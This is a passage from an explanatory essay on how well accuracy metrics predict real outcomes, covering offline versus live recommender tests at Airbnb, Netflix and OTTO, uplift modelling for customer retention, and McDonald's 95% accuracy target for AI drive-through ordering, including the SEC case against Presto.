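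Reaching the 10% goal, a fixed accuracy target, did not settle whether to launch the system. However, the Prize is weaker evidence than the Booking.com study about whether accuracy increases sales, because Netflix based its decision on offline measurements and engineering effort, not on an A/B test of the winning system. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), a study based on simulated users, cites the engineers' account as a sign that real recommenders may already have reached the point where more accuracy brings little. In its simulations, better offline scores predicted better live results, but each further gain in the score improved live results by less.

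### When offline gains carried over at Airbnb

Airbnb's move to neural networks is a more encouraging case. Airbnb's main offline score was NDCG, which depends on how high a model ranks the home the guest went on to book. A booked home scores 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.30 in ninth and 0.29 in tenth. Moving it from second to first therefore adds 0.37, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds only 0.01. This fits how people search, since they pay most attention to the top of the list.

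The first network that Haldar and colleagues launched left bookings unchanged. Their first breakthrough came from training a network to improve NDCG directly. They later combined that network with two other kinds of model, then replaced this complicated system with a simpler, larger network trained on ten times as much data. They show gains in both NDCG and bookings across the launched models, and describe the programme as one of the most impactful uses of machine learning at Airbnb.

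The selection effect here is the reverse of Booking.com's. The comparison covers only models good enough to launch, and Haldar and colleagues say that failed attempts outnumbered successful ones. A team that looked only at launches would overestimate how reliable offline scores are. Eppo's *Machine learning teams are AB experimentation teams* says that when Airbnb's ranking team compared 20 versions, most did very well offline but had no effect in production. This account is second-hand, and Eppo sells A/B testing software.

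One of the failures does show that an offline test can catch a problem without showing the model to guests. Haldar and colleagues gave a network each home's identity number so that it could learn what was special about that home. NDCG rose significantly on the training data but not on the test data. Even the most popular home can be booked at most 365 times a year, so the network was memorising a handful of bookings.

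*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains why NDCG and conversion are often inconsistent. The stored data cover only the homes that the old model showed. If a new model's top result is an excellent home that guests have never seen, the data contain no booking for it, so the new model gets no credit.

An offline test at Airbnb takes one or two hours and an A/B test takes weeks, partly because guests typically travel only twice a year. Zhang and colleagues added a quicker live test between the two, called interleaving, which mixes both models' results into one list. Suppose the old model ranks five homes a, b, c, d, e and the new one ranks b, c, a, f, g. The site pairs the top home from each model, a and b, and flips a coin to decide which model's home goes first in every pair. Home c is next for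 both models, so it enters the list without counting for either. The next pair is d from the old model and f from the new one. If the guest books f, the new model gets credit. Each guest compares the two models directly, and the test needs about one-fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. Zhang and colleagues also developed a method that needs as little as one-hundredth.

### Agreement between offline and live results in 2025 and 2026

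Several recent industry studies have found close agreement between offline scores and business results, usually when the score resembles the result. The German online retailer OTTO ran one of the clearest tests. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained one recommendation model that they could adjust to favour either clicks or orders. They randomly divided shoppers into five groups, gave each group a different setting and recorded 26.5 million displays of recommendations over two weeks in 2024.

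Their main offline metric, Recall@20, is the share of cases in which the model's top 20 suggestions included the item the shopper clicked next. They also defined order density as the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. The table shows roughly how much each live metric changed when the offline metric rose by 1%.

| Offline metric | Live metric | Change for a 1% rise | 95% interval |
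|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per display | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

The last row shows a mild version of Booking.com's problem, because a model that was better at predicting clicks attracted clicks that were less likely to lead to an order. OTTO still sold more because the extra clicks more than made up for this. The product of the two offline metrics, which covers both clicks and orders, was the best guide to sales. But all five groups used versions of the same model, so the results don't show that the metrics would work as well for comparing models with different designs.

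Netflix now has an offline measure that predicts live results well for one use. It estimates how much viewing is added by each row of titles that staff put together for the home page. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) compares the measure's estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows and measured the loss of viewing. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the test results, partly because they target the same quantity as the tests, the viewing Netflix would lose without the row. A count of how often people play titles from a row would include viewing that would have happened anyway.

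*Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a new model for Discover, a content feed with hundreds of millions of daily users. In week-long tests on 1% of Discover's traffic, the rise in activity closely matched the offline gain. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) also reports an offline gain followed by a live one, for a model that suggests search filters. That model was trained on data linking each filter to the bookings that came from searches using it. Both papers describe successful systems, and companies have less reason to publish failures.

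The link between offline scores and business results can also vary within one company. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compares offline scores with advertising revenue at two stages of one advertising system. The relationship was weaker at the matching stage than at the pre-ranking stage. The paper's explanation is that a model's score predicts revenue well only if that model has most of the influence over which advertisements go through. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that measured differences between models may owe as much to how the offline test is set up, such as which records to leave out and how to divide the data, as to the models themselves.

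An offline score is therefore a usable guide when it measures something close to the business result, when the model it scores largely determines what customers see, and when the company has checked it against its own past A/B tests. Even then, companies mostly use it to choose which changes to A/B test. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system for automating research on recommendation models that combines several click and watch-time metrics into one score. The system promotes a change if it improves on the current version's score without worsening any protected metric by more than a set margin. A/B tests then measure the effect on total viewing time and other business results.

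A strict offline threshold can reject good models. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) argues that wrongly rejecting a good model at this stage is much worse than wrongly accepting a bad one. An A/B test will expose the bad model within weeks, but the rejected model is never tested, so the company doesn't find out that it missed an improvement.

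## Predicting which customers leave and keeping them

Booking.com's models mostly predicted something the company could use, even when better predictions didn't lead to more bookings. Models that predict which customers will leave have a more basic problem, because they don't predict which customers the company could persuade to stay.

Subscription businesses call the loss of customers churn. In the mid-2010s, mobile phone providers lost 15 to 30% of their subscribers each year, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. Companies usually respond by training a model to estimate each customer's risk of leaving, then sending a discount or gift to those most likely to leave. This makes sense only if those customers are also the ones an offer can persuade to stay.

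### Risk and uplift

The effect of an offer on a customer is its uplift, the chance that the customer stays with the offer minus the chance that they stay without it:

uplift = P(stays, with offer) − P(stays, without offer)

Suppose a company can afford 200 offers and has two groups of 200 customers. Customers in one group have a 60% risk of leaving, which an offer reduces to 58%. Customers in the other have a 30% risk, which an offer reduces to 15%.

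| | 60% risk group | 30% risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without an offer | 120 | 60 |
| Leave with an offer | 116 | 30 |
| Uplift | 2 points | 15 points |
| Customers kept by 200 offers | 4 | 30 |

A company that ranks customers by risk sends its offers to the 60% group and keeps 4 customers, whereas ranking them by uplift would keep 30. The risk estimates in this example are exactly right, so the company could not close this gap by improving them.

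Even a model that identified exactly which 180 customers were going to leave would solve only part of the problem. The company would stop wasting offers on people who were staying anyway, but if it made an offer to all 180, it would keep 34 of them (assuming the offer drove nobody away) and lose the other 146. The model wouldn't show which 34 the offer would persuade. Companies are in nearly this position whenever a customer phones to cancel. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) points out that the company then has no need to predict anything, but it still can't keep everyone. Customers also learn that threatening to leave earns them a discount.

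Uplift can also be negative. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a trial with about 65,000 customers of a wireless company, which recommended better-suited price plans to some customers but not others. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who received a recommendation left, compared with 6% of the others. The data supported two explanations, that the message broke customers' habit of staying and that it drew their attention to how they had been using the service.

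### Ascarza's field experiments

In *Retention Futility* (2018), the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza directly compared the two ways of choosing customers, using field experiments at two firms. A wireless provider in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal message. Both firms chose at random who would get the offer.

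The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* outlines the method. A firm first tries its offer on a random sample of customers. It then uses the results and those customers' characteristics and past behaviour to model how strongly each kind of customer responds. Finally, it ranks its remaining customers by predicted response and makes the offer to the highest-ranked. The conventional method ranks the same customers by their predicted risk of leaving.

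Ascarza could compare the two rankings without a new live campaign because the firms had made their offers at random. Some customers near the top of each list had received the offer and others had not, and the difference in churn between these two groups is an estimate of the effect of targeting customers by that list. Churn was 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower when the offers went to the most responsive customers instead of the riskiest. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers raised churn.

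These are large differences for a change that costs nothing beyond the trial. However, Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's “Retention Futility”*, makes clear that they come from simulations on the data from both experiments. Neither firm compared the two lists in a live campaign, and a model built from one campaign may work less well on the next, when the offer or the season has changed.

Uplift also doesn't account for how much a customer is worth or what the offer costs. The expected gain from an offer is roughly the uplift multiplied by the customer's value, minus the cost of the offer. A $10 offer pays for itself in the 30% group if a customer is worth more than about $67, but in the 60% group only if a customer is worth more than $500. If customers are worth $1,000 each in the 60% group and $50 each in the 30% group, the company should therefore make the offer only to the 60% group. *Managing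 Churn to Maximize Profits* (Lemmens and Gupta, 2020) ranks customers by the profit an offer adds. In two field experiments, this method produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

### Estimating uplift

A company can't estimate uplift by watching its overall retention rate, which can rise without any campaign. Ascarza and colleagues give an example with 500 loyal customers, of whom 70% stay each year, and 500 less loyal ones, of whom 20% stay. The overall retention rate is 45% in the first year and rises to about 70% by the fifth because the less loyal customers have left, not because anyone has become more loyal. A manager who launched a retention campaign in the first year could easily credit it with the rise.

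So the company needs a randomised trial, followed by a model of the difference between customers who received the offer and those who did not. One simple way to build it is to train an ordinary model on each group and, for a new customer, subtract one prediction from the other. The teaching notebook *Customer Retention and Churn Interventions* demonstrates this method on simulated customers. Ascarza used a random forest adapted to estimate the difference.

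An uplift model has no accuracy score in the ordinary sense, because a customer either receives the offer or doesn't, and the company never observes both outcomes to compare with the prediction. Researchers instead score how well the model ranks customers. According to *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025), they rank customers by the offer's estimated effect and draw a Qini curve, which plots how many extra customers the offer has kept as the company works down the list. The Qini coefficient measures how far this curve lies above the one for customers in random order.

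Uplift is harder to estimate than risk because the trial splits the customers and the effect is usually small. Suppose the company studies 1,000 customers from the 60% group. The standard error of their risk, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 1.5 points. To estimate uplift, the company must compare one half with the other, which doubles the standard error to 3.1 points, more than the 2-point uplift it is trying to measure. The trial would need about 19,000 customers for an 80% chance of detecting that uplift at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 240 to detect the 15-point uplift in the 30% group. Targeting needs still more data, because the company must also know how uplift differs between customers.

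The company's records may also be of little use for predicting who will respond. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) analysed many marketing trials together, covering nearly half a million customers. About two-thirds of the variation in response came from differences between customers that the recorded data did not capture. Response also weakened as the firm contacted the same people repeatedly, so an estimate from a first campaign may be too high for a fifth.

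### Uplift targeting in 2025 and 2026

Companies now use uplift models, although published results are often less clear than Ascarza's. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a randomised trial at a subscription service that had been messaging customers with a low predicted chance of staying. Some customer groups reacted badly to the messages. An uplift model that selected 6.47% of customers did better than the old rule on one-month retention.

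*Segment Discovery* (2024) reports closely matching figures, apparently from the same trial. Customers with retention scores above 0.6 had an uplift close to zero. By one estimate, messaging only the 6.5% of customers with the highest uplift would raise retention by 3.9% compared with messaging nobody, and by 2.8% compared with messaging everybody. In a second estimate from the same data, these gains were 1.3% and 0.2%.

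Both estimates of the gain over messaging nobody look too high. If only 6.5% of customers receive a message, overall retention can rise by 3.9% only if retention among those customers rises by 60% of the company's average rate. Even the lower estimate requires a rise of 20% of that rate, which is a lot for a message to achieve. The number of customers to target was also the one that gave the highest of these same estimates, and choosing it that way favours lucky results. The finding that many messages were wasted is more believable than the size of the gain.

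Effects on retention can be hard to confirm, even in a live experiment. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a test in which a job-matching platform changed its recommendations to keep more users, particularly those getting little exposure. Churn fell, but the change was statistically inconclusive, both overall and in every subgroup.

Some companies have made trials a routine part of their marketing. The company in *Hierarchical Causal Uplift Modeling in Overlapping Customer Journeys* (2026) withholds messages from the same randomly chosen users across several experiments, then compares purchases across its whole active user base, including people who would never have qualified for a message. A cloud provider's sales programme was already choosing accounts with a pair of models of the kind described above. *VALOR* (2026) tested a replacement against that pair in a four-month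 live experiment. *LCM-Promo* (2026) uses data from a randomised trial to score a new model for allocating promotions. The new model roughly matched an uplift random forest on two measures and did worse on a third. The paper presents that comparison only as a check before live testing.

### When ranking by risk is good enough

Ranking by risk works as well as ranking by uplift if the offer persuades the same share of would-be leavers in every group. Provided that the offer drives nobody away, uplift is the risk multiplied by that share:

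uplift = risk × share of would-be leavers whom the offer keeps

In the worked example, the company can persuade 1 in 30 would-be leavers to stay in the group with a 60% risk of leaving, and 1 in 2 in the group with a 30% risk, so ranking customers by risk fails. If the share were 1 in 5 in both groups, the uplifts would be 12 and 6 points, and the company would be right to start with the riskiest customers.

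*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes tests of discounts for digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In the first experiment, the discounts affected churn most among the tenth of subscribers with the highest predicted risk of leaving. But the discounts had not yet raised revenue after 18 months, and the paper estimates that they would have if the newspaper had chosen the subscribers better.

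The formula also shows that uplift can't be larger than risk. An offer can lower a 3% risk by at most 3 percentage points, so a company can safely use a risk model to rule out its most loyal customers, even if the model is poor at choosing among the rest. A small company may be unable to go further, because a trial of a weak offer needs thousands of customers. It can still withhold offers from a random part of its high-risk list to check that they aren't driving people away.

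Companies mostly rank customers by their risk of leaving because that is what their models predict. Ascarza and colleagues, a group of twelve retention specialists, concluded that researchers had put "an inordinate amount of effort" into predicting churn and much less into deciding whom to target. Palmer Jones reports a later talk to publishers in *Media companies are targeting the wrong readers with retention efforts*. Ascarza told them that retention teams say they want to know which customers are receptive to retention efforts, but don't act on it. She compared these teams to a doctor who knows which patients are most likely to die but not how any of them would respond to treatment.

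### A churn project at DeepNetwork

A company that ranks customers by risk also has to explain its model's scores to the people who will use them. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) followed a project to predict which business clients of a subsidiary would cancel. The parent was an e-commerce and media company they call DeepNetwork, where Passi worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017.

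The data scientists had two models, with "accuracy" of about 20% and 30%. By this they meant precision, so most of the customers the models flagged did not leave. The subsidiary's business analyst had expected 80 or 90% and described those expectations as "shattered". The project manager distrusted high scores too. He complained that when his team reported a figure such as 90%, business colleagues took it to mean 90% confidence that the customers on the list would leave. Accuracy in the usual sense does not mean that, as the factory example showed.

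The low scores were less of a failure than the analyst thought. The subsidiary's chief technology officer said that it contacted about 2,700 customers a month, and that a list of that size would be "gold" if it included all 500 who might leave. Such a list would have a precision of 19%, slightly lower than that of the worse of the two models. A list of 1,000 that included all 500 would be even better for him, but its precision would be 50%, well short of what the analyst had hoped for. The officer's first priority was recall, which the "accuracy" score didn't measure.

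The team gradually stopped presenting the models' performance score first. It gave the business a list of customers ranked by risk instead of labelling each one as likely or unlikely to leave, and this drew less attention to how many labels were wrong. Performance metrics came up once in the hour-long meeting where the team presented its results. The analysts called the results useful because they already watched the factors that most influenced the models' predictions, such as how much a customer used the service. That made the models easier to trust, but it did not show that contacting the customers would keep them. The analysts agreed to run pilot tests to see whether using the list lowered churn.

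The project manager also warned that the patterns in the data would change once the business acted on the list and customers stopped cancelling. The model's score would change too. Suppose a model flags 100 customers, 30 of whom would leave without an offer, and the company's offers keep 15 of those 30. Because the offers worked, only 15 of the 100 leave, and the model's measured precision falls from 30% to 15%.

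## McDonald's and the 95% accuracy target for drive-through orders

McDonald's reportedly wanted its AI ordering system to get at least 95% of drive-through orders right before using it more widely. This target can be compared with human performance, because workers do the same job and researchers have measured their accuracy for years. Staffed drive-throughs usually get less than 90% of orders right.

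### The IBM trial

In 2021 McDonald's and IBM began testing a system that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. The system ran at more than 100 restaurants, and McDonald's wanted to find out whether it could simplify work for the crew and give customers a faster, better experience (Morris, 2024, *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*). In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it was ending the partnership. The restaurants had until July 26 to switch the system off (ABC News, *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*).

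The 95% figure comes from the trade publication Nation's Restaurant News, which reported that McDonald's was aiming for order accuracy of at least 95% before adopting the system more broadly. It also reported that the brokerage BTIG had put the system's accuracy in the low 80s in 2022. The gap of more than ten points may explain why McDonald's ended the trial, but this is an inference, because the company never gave it as the reason. In its statement, the company mentioned only "an opportunity to explore voice ordering solutions more broadly", and it declined to comment on the system's accuracy.

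Other explanations fit the same facts. BTIG's figure was about two years old by then, and the system may have improved. McDonald's had signed a partnership with Google at the end of 2023 and may have preferred a different supplier. Morris noted that it was unclear whether the system had made service any faster, one of the stated goals. The system had also become a joke on TikTok, where customers posted videos of orders that included nine sweet teas or ice cream with ketchup. A company might end a trial over such publicity whatever the average accuracy was.

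ABC News cites unnamed sources who said the system also had trouble with accents and dialects. An overall accuracy figure hides this problem, since a system could be right for 95% of all customers but for a much smaller share of those with a particular accent or dialect. Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot* points out that a single system is hard to build because McDonald's has about 13,600 restaurants in the United States, in places with different dialects and ordering styles.

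### How often staff get an order right

Every summer the market research company Intouch Insight sends mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, to drive-throughs. Each shopper answers yes or no to whether the restaurant filled the order correctly and completely, including special requests. In the company's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), which covers 165 visits to each of 13 chains, 89.3% of orders were correct, 2.4 percentage points more than the year before. With more than 2,000 visits a year, a rise of that size is unlikely to be chance. The yearly average from 2018 to 2025 was between 84% and 89% (Intouch Insight, 2025).

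McDonald's was one of the more accurate chains during the IBM trial. In 2022, the year of BTIG's report, it tied for first place with 89% of orders correct (Fortune, 2022). Its six-year average was 88% (Fortune, 2025), while Chick-fil-A had the highest, at 92%.

A few chains have passed 95% in a single year. Dutch Bros, a drinks chain, fell from 96% in 2025 to 94% in 2026, while Starbucks rose from 88% to 96%. With 165 visits to each chain, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about three points. Arby's had the best 2026 score among chains that mainly sell food, at 93%.

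Orders placed with an employee at the counter averaged 95% accuracy, according to Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025). Conditions are easier there than at the drive-through, where customers speak into a microphone from their cars and may not open the bag until they have driven away.

If the 95% target referred to finished orders, McDonald's wanted IBM's system to be about six points more accurate than the company's own staff. But the staff figure comes from mystery shoppers, who check the food, while the trial's reported figures may describe an earlier step, so the two may not be comparable.

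### Several meanings of "accuracy"

A drive-through order passes through several stages, and companies use the word "accuracy" for different ones:

- Word accuracy is the share of spoken words that the system recognises correctly.
- Order-entry accuracy is the share of orders that reach the kitchen's screen as the customer gave them.
- The completion rate is the share of orders that the system takes from start to finish without staff help.
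- Bag accuracy is the share of customers who receive exactly what they ordered. Mystery shoppers measure this one.

Word accuracy can make a voice ordering system sound much better than it is. In 2021 Presto, a company that sold voice ordering to restaurants, advertised speech recognition "with over 94% accuracy even in noisy environments". If this meant 94% of words and errors were independent, a 20-word order would have only a 29% chance of containing no misheard word. More than 29% of orders would come out right, because mishearing "please" does no harm and customers can correct mistakes, but a restaurant owner who read the figure as 94% of orders could expect far more correct orders than the system delivered.

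The difference between order entry and the bag matters more for judging the McDonald's target. A bag is normally right only if somebody enters the order correctly and the kitchen then makes and packs it correctly:

bag accuracy = order-entry accuracy × share of correctly entered orders that the kitchen fills correctly

Suppose the kitchen correctly fills 94% of the orders that are entered correctly, an invented figure. For 89.3% of bags to be right, staff must then enter about 95% of orders correctly, so a 95% target for order entry would only have required IBM's system to match them. If the system's order-entry accuracy was 82%, about 77% of bags would have been right. Intouch Insight's list of errors in 2026 doesn't show how many came from order entry and how many from the kitchen. A special request went unfulfilled in 43% of the incorrect orders, but either the person taking the order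 or the cook could have been responsible.

The completion rate can fall as accuracy rises, because a system that hands difficult orders to an employee will get more orders right. There is a hint of this in Intouch Insight's January 2025 visits, in which shoppers went to 40 restaurants with voice AI at each of three chains.

| Chain | Visits in which staff stepped in | Orders correct |
|---|---|---|
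| Bojangles | 3% | 78% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% |

Bojangles had the fewest handovers (3%) and the lowest accuracy (78%), although Wendy's had many handovers and did little better. Forty visits per chain are too few to establish a pattern. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase* presents the low handover rate as evidence that Bojangles has the more mature technology, and leaves out its accuracy.

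Hi Auto, which supplies the Bojangles system, reports 93% completion and 96% accuracy across all its customers. The shoppers' 78% at Bojangles is too far below 96% for chance alone to explain. Part of the difference may be that Hi Auto counts orders entered correctly, while the shoppers count bags filled correctly. The figures also cover different restaurants and dates.

### Presto's hidden order-takers

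The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how a completion rate misled Presto's investors. In January 2023 Presto claimed "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95%, but these counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Presto was also paying people in the Philippines, India and elsewhere to work on the orders. These workers entered every order in the first version of Presto's own system, which it began to install in September 2022, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version, which it began testing in June 2023.

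Some of Presto's executives saw the problem at the time, and one complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". After the SEC began investigating, Presto disclosed how much it relied on these workers and reported that even its own version of the non-intervention rate averaged 85%. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to commit further violations.

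A year before that complaint, another Presto executive had written that accuracy was "not a major concern" with people involved, because they could raise it to 95% or more. A supplier can meet a 95% accuracy target by hiring enough people. The restaurant's own staff would still have less to do, so the owner might be satisfied, but the supplier would be paying for the labour the AI was supposed to replace. Whether the service could stay cheap would depend on how much of the work the AI did, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

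### How far to trust the improvement in 2026

Intouch Insight repeated its voice-AI visits in the summers of 2025 and 2026, visiting each of three chains 40 times each summer. At these locations, 82.5% of orders were correct in 2025 (99 of 120) and 90.8% in 2026 (109 of 120). The AI locations were below the main study's average of 87% in 2025 and slightly above its average in 2026. They also did better in 2026 than other restaurants of the same chains, according to Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026).

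Ten more correct orders is weak evidence of improvement. The 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 89% for the 2025 figure and 86% to 96% for the 2026 one. The rise is 8.3 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 17. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 times in 100. An improvement is more likely than not, but it could be very small or very large. The lead over the 2026 average of 89.3% is well within the margin of error.

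The 90.8% also includes 28 visits on which the AI took no part of the order. In 2026 the AI took some or all of the order on 92 of the 120 visits and completed 77 of them. The score must cover all 120, because no whole number of correct orders out of 92 or 77 rounds to 90.8%. Eleven orders were wrong, so at least 66 of the 77 that the AI completed, or 86%, were right. The corresponding figure for 2025 was 81%. That year, 95% of the orders that employees took over were right, but there were only about 25 of them.

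Whether the AI is doing more of the work depends on which orders are counted. Its completion rate fell from 72% in 2025 to 64% in 2026 across all orders at AI locations, but rose from about 77% to 84% among orders it took part in. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a figure from the trade magazine QSR that 40% of AI orders were completed without an employee, double the year before, at the same three chains that Intouch Insight visited in 2026. The two counts presumably use different definitions of an intervention.

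Intouch Insight (2024) reported an earlier figure of 95% accuracy on visits where customers believed they had spoken to an AI. The company's results, in order, are 95%, 83%, 82.5% and 90.8%. The 12-point drop in a year probably came from changes in the chains and restaurants visited and from chance variation in small samples, rather than from worse technology. The same factors could explain part of the latest rise.

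### Time, extra sales and satisfaction

The same visits measured things that matter more directly to a restaurant's business, and the table shows the results for both summers. It compares the 2025 results with the average of all 13 chains. For 2026, it compares some results with the same three chains, which is fairer.

| Measure | AI locations, 2025 | All chains, 2025 | AI locations, 2026 | Comparison, 2026 |
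|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders correct | 82.5% | 87% | 90.8% | 89.3% (all chains) |
| Time from ordering to leaving | 3 min 53 s | 4 min 15 s | – | – |
| Total time in the drive-through | – | 5 min 35 s | 5 min 14 s | 5 min 15 s (same chains) |
| Customer offered an extra item | 71% | 58% | 79.2% | about 59% (same chains) |
| Customer satisfied | 97% | 91% | 94.2% | 93.8% (all chains) |
| Customer had to repeat the order | 34% | 22% | nearly 30% | – |

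In 2025 the AI locations got more orders wrong and made more customers repeat themselves, yet more of their customers were satisfied. Intouch Insight attributes this to customers valuing the speed and enjoying the novelty. In 2026 satisfaction was about three points lower even though accuracy was higher. That difference is within the margin of error for 120 visits, so it is at most a hint that the novelty was wearing off.

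The 2026 comparison with the same chains showed no speed advantage. The advantage in 2025 may have come partly from comparing the AI locations with a group that included some slow chains, such as Chick-fil-A. The sales benefit did persist. An AI offers an extra item far more reliably than a busy employee, and Restaurant Business writes that this has increased the average amount customers spend. IBM's reported accuracy in the low 80s would not have measured that benefit.

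Daily Voice's *Intouch Insight Releases Annual Drive-Thru Study For 2026* (2026) reports that 38.4% of the shoppers chose speed as the most important part of a drive-through visit, while 28.4% chose order accuracy. In the 2025 study, the correlation between a chain's accuracy and its customers' satisfaction was only about 0.05 across the 13 chains. For example, KFC had the lowest accuracy (79%) but 92% satisfaction, while Dunkin' had 91% accuracy and 87% satisfaction.

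Customers do still care about wrong orders. Intouch Insight lists accuracy, along with friendliness, among the strongest influences on satisfaction. But chains differ in so many other ways, such as their food and how polite their staff are, that the effect of accuracy disappears in comparisons of whole chains.

### Working out a break-even accuracy

Instead of using the 95% target, a restaurant could calculate how many more errors the AI can make than employees before the errors cancel out its financial benefit. Suppose, using invented amounts, that wages saved and profit on extra items, minus the supplier's fee, make each AI order worth $0.65 more than one an employee takes, before counting mistakes. The restaurant then gains $65 per 100 AI orders. If a wrong order costs $4, for the replacement food and the time spent fixing it, that $65 covers about 16 extra errors. If a wrong order costs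 $15, because some customers don't come back, it covers only about 4.

The break-even accuracy follows from this:

break-even accuracy = staff accuracy − gain per order / cost of a wrong order

The table shows the result for two possible values of staff accuracy, 89% (based on what the shoppers found in the bag) and 95% (what staff might achieve if only order-entry errors count).

| Cost of a wrong order | Extra errors that use up the gain, per 100 orders | Break-even accuracy if staff score 89% | Break-even accuracy if staff score 95% |
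|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 16 | 73% | 79% |
| $8 | 8 | 81% | 87% |
| $15 | 4 | 85% | 91% |

Every figure in the last two columns is below 95%, so a 95% target would rule out systems that were worth using. A system with 82% accuracy, about what BTIG reported, would make seven more errors per 100 orders than staff with 89% accuracy. At $4 per error the restaurant would come out $37 ahead, but at $15 it would lose $40. Deciding whether IBM's system was good enough therefore required knowing the cost of a wrong order. As with the bank's blocked payments, the largest part of that cost is the hardest to estimate.

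The gain per order is uncertain too. McDonald's expects its newest system to free at least 50 hours of work a week in each restaurant. At an assumed $15 an hour, that is $750 a week, or $0.65 an order for a restaurant with about 1,150 weekly drive-through orders but only $0.25 for one with 3,000. At $0.25 an order, a restaurant could tolerate about 6 extra errors per 100 orders if each error costs $4, but fewer than 2 if each costs $15. The freed hours are worth money only if the restaurant pays for fewer hours or finds other useful work for its staff.

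The best argument for a high target is that an AI's mistake may cost more than an employee's, while the formula assumes they cost the same. An employee who forgets the ketchup annoys one customer, but an AI that keeps adding items while the customer begs it to stop may end up in a widely watched video. Restaurant Business reported that Taco Bell had to rethink its system after a man ordered 18,000 waters. Suppose that a staff error costs $4, staff score 89%, and the gain is still $0.65. The break-even accuracy then rises to about 86% if an AI error costs $8, and to 95% if it costs about $22.

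A target above the staff's accuracy makes sense if the AI's mistakes are several times as expensive as theirs, or if the system costs more to run than it saves. McDonald's may have believed one of these things. But limiting the size of orders the AI can accept without an employee would address expensive mistakes better than a higher accuracy target, because the most embarrassing errors occur in a tiny share of orders and hardly affect accuracy.

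### Voice ordering since the trial

Other chains have expanded voice ordering without announcing a target like McDonald's. *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024) reports that Taco Bell was using it at just over 100 drive-throughs in 13 states in July 2024. *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it had reached more than 890 in 38 states by October 2026. Omilia, which supplies the system, sees early signs of lower staff turnover at those restaurants, with sales equal or better. An executive of Taco Bell's parent company says more workers are staying because the job is easier.

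Staff turnover is a large cost for restaurants. Workers in accommodation and food services quit at a rate of 3.5% a month in August 2026, which would mean about 42 resignations a year for every 100 jobs. If voice ordering reduced turnover even slightly, the saving could matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy. But Omilia has an interest in the result, and restaurants that adopt a new system early may already be better run. A chain could test this by choosing at random which restaurants get the system first.

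Checkers and Rally's, two burger brands under one company, have handled more than 11 million orders by AI in 2026 and plan to have it at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. They emphasize that the share of orders needing help from the crew has halved since January. This higher completion rate saves work, but the Bojangles result is a reason to ask for the accuracy over the same period.

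Chick-fil-A is keeping people at its drive-throughs, according to a headline on Fortune's *McDonald's* topic page. Its results show what it could lose by changing. In 2026 its visits were the slowest of the 13 chains, at just over seven minutes, but 98% of its customers were satisfied. In 2025 its accuracy was an ordinary 87%, but 93% of shoppers called its service friendly, the highest share of any chain. Restaurant Business argues for caution at McDonald's for a similar reason, because a bot removes one of the few moments when an employee can greet a customer warmly. It also warns that people may see the change as an attack on jobs. An accuracy target, whether 85% or 95%, doesn't measure hospitality or public reaction.

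McDonald's is trying again, and in June 2026 it was testing a voice agent called Archy, built with Google, at five restaurants. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the company will begin a US rollout in 2027, as part of a wider system called ArchIQ that also tracks stock and weighs each bag before it leaves the window. Weighing could catch a missing burger whether the AI or the kitchen made the mistake. McDonald's hopes that ArchIQ, together with savings on supplies and marketing, will bring each US restaurant about $100,000 a year in cash flow. At the assumed $15 an hour, the 50 weekly hours would account for $39,000 of that.

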